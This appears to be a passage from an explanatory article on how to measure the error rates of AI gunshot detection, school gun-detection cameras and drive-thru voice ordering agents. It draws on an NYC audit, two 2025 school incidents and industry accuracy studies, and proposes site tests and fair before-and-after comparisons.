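The New York City Comptroller (2024) audited the police department's use of the system and found that 8% to 20% of alerts were confirmed as shootings in eight sampled months of 2022 and 2023. The results for June 2023 show why the false-alarm rate is still unclear.

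| What police found, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Could not confirm a shooting | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Between 13% and 95% of the alerts were real gunfire, depending on whether all the unconfirmed alerts were false or all were real. SoundThinking argues that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false, since a shooter can leave before police arrive and there may be no casings or witnesses. That is a fair objection to counting all 771 unconfirmed alerts as false, but it doesn't show that they were real.

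A city can reduce this uncertainty by firing blanks at known times and places, then checking how many shots the system detects and how accurately it locates them. To measure false alarms, the city would also need to record other sounds whose source it knows, such as fireworks. Because echoes differ by neighborhood, it would have to run both tests in several neighborhoods.

Even without a precise error rate, the audit shows how much work the alerts created. Police had to respond to all 940, and about seven in eight didn't lead to a confirmed shooting.

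### Two school cases from 2025

On January 22, 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself. The school had gun-detection software from Omnilert connected to its cameras, but the software didn't detect the weapon. The school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. Omnilert said the gun wasn't visible to the cameras.

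Both explanations involve the cameras' position. A better model might recognize a gun that covers only a few pixels, but no model can recognize one that is out of view. The district could have found either problem beforehand by walking through the school with a replica gun and recording where the software detected it.

On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's snack packet as a possible gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old. Omnilert later said its process had worked as intended, because the system is meant to flag possible threats for people to check.

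The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and canceled it, but the principal hadn't seen the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for backup. The staff's review was correct but didn't protect the student. A site test should therefore include canceled alarms and check that everyone who received the alert also gets the cancellation before police respond.

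These two cases show how a miss and a false alarm can happen, but not how often either does. Other schools use the same software, so it could also mistake a common snack packet for a gun there, as it did in Baltimore County. The supplier could test similar packets once and update every school. A badly placed camera, as in Antioch, is usually a local fault, so each school would have to check its own cameras.

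### Staff backup and comparison with human workers

Operators often reply that staff back up the AI, and the summer 2025 results offer some support for this argument. According to Intouch Insight, orders were 95% accurate when staff took over partway and 81% accurate when AI took the whole order. Staff took over only about 25 times, so the gap could be due to chance. But they probably got the harder orders, which makes their accuracy more impressive.

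Staff can only help if something alerts them. An agent does this when it asks for help understanding a driver, but not when it confidently records the wrong drink. To guard against a different kind of error, Bo-Linda attaches a picture of the car to each order at restaurants with two lanes, so employees can match food to customers. This helps when cars merge out of order, but it wouldn't remove an item that the agent overheard from the next lane.

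Human backup also needs enough staff for the worst day. NBC Miami reports that Presto, another supplier, disclosed in 2023 that it used workers in places such as the Philippines and India to help complete orders. (It introduced a fully autonomous version in 2024.) Remote workers can cover many restaurants because the restaurants rarely all need help at once. If an update doubles the share of orders that need help, they all need more help at the same time, and drivers wait everywhere. Waymo had the same problem when a power failure made many of its cars request confirmation at once.

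A low crew-intervention rate also doesn't prove that the agent worked alone, because a remote worker may correct an order without the restaurant's crew knowing. A buyer should ask how often remote workers intervene as well as how often the crew does.

The other common reply is that people make mistakes too. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* found errors in 10.7% of orders in its main part, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from a voice agent. The study also says that locations with voice AI led on accuracy. But their 90.8% is only 1.5 points above the main study's average, and with 120 visits the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Staff also took many of the orders on those visits.

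Suppliers' comparisons can also mislead by mixing different measurements. SoundHound says its AI can take more than 90% of orders without human help, compared with a typical human accuracy of 80% to 85%. The 90% figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a system could complete every order without help and still get a quarter of them wrong.

Even a fair comparison of averages can hide restaurants where the agent is worse than the staff it replaced. Suppose the staff at every restaurant get 89% of orders right, while the agent gets 93% at 450 restaurants and 75% at 50. The agent's average is 91.2%, but customers at those 50 restaurants get more than twice as many wrong orders as before. A chain can check for this by comparing samples of orders from the same restaurants before and after installation, using the same definition of a correct order.
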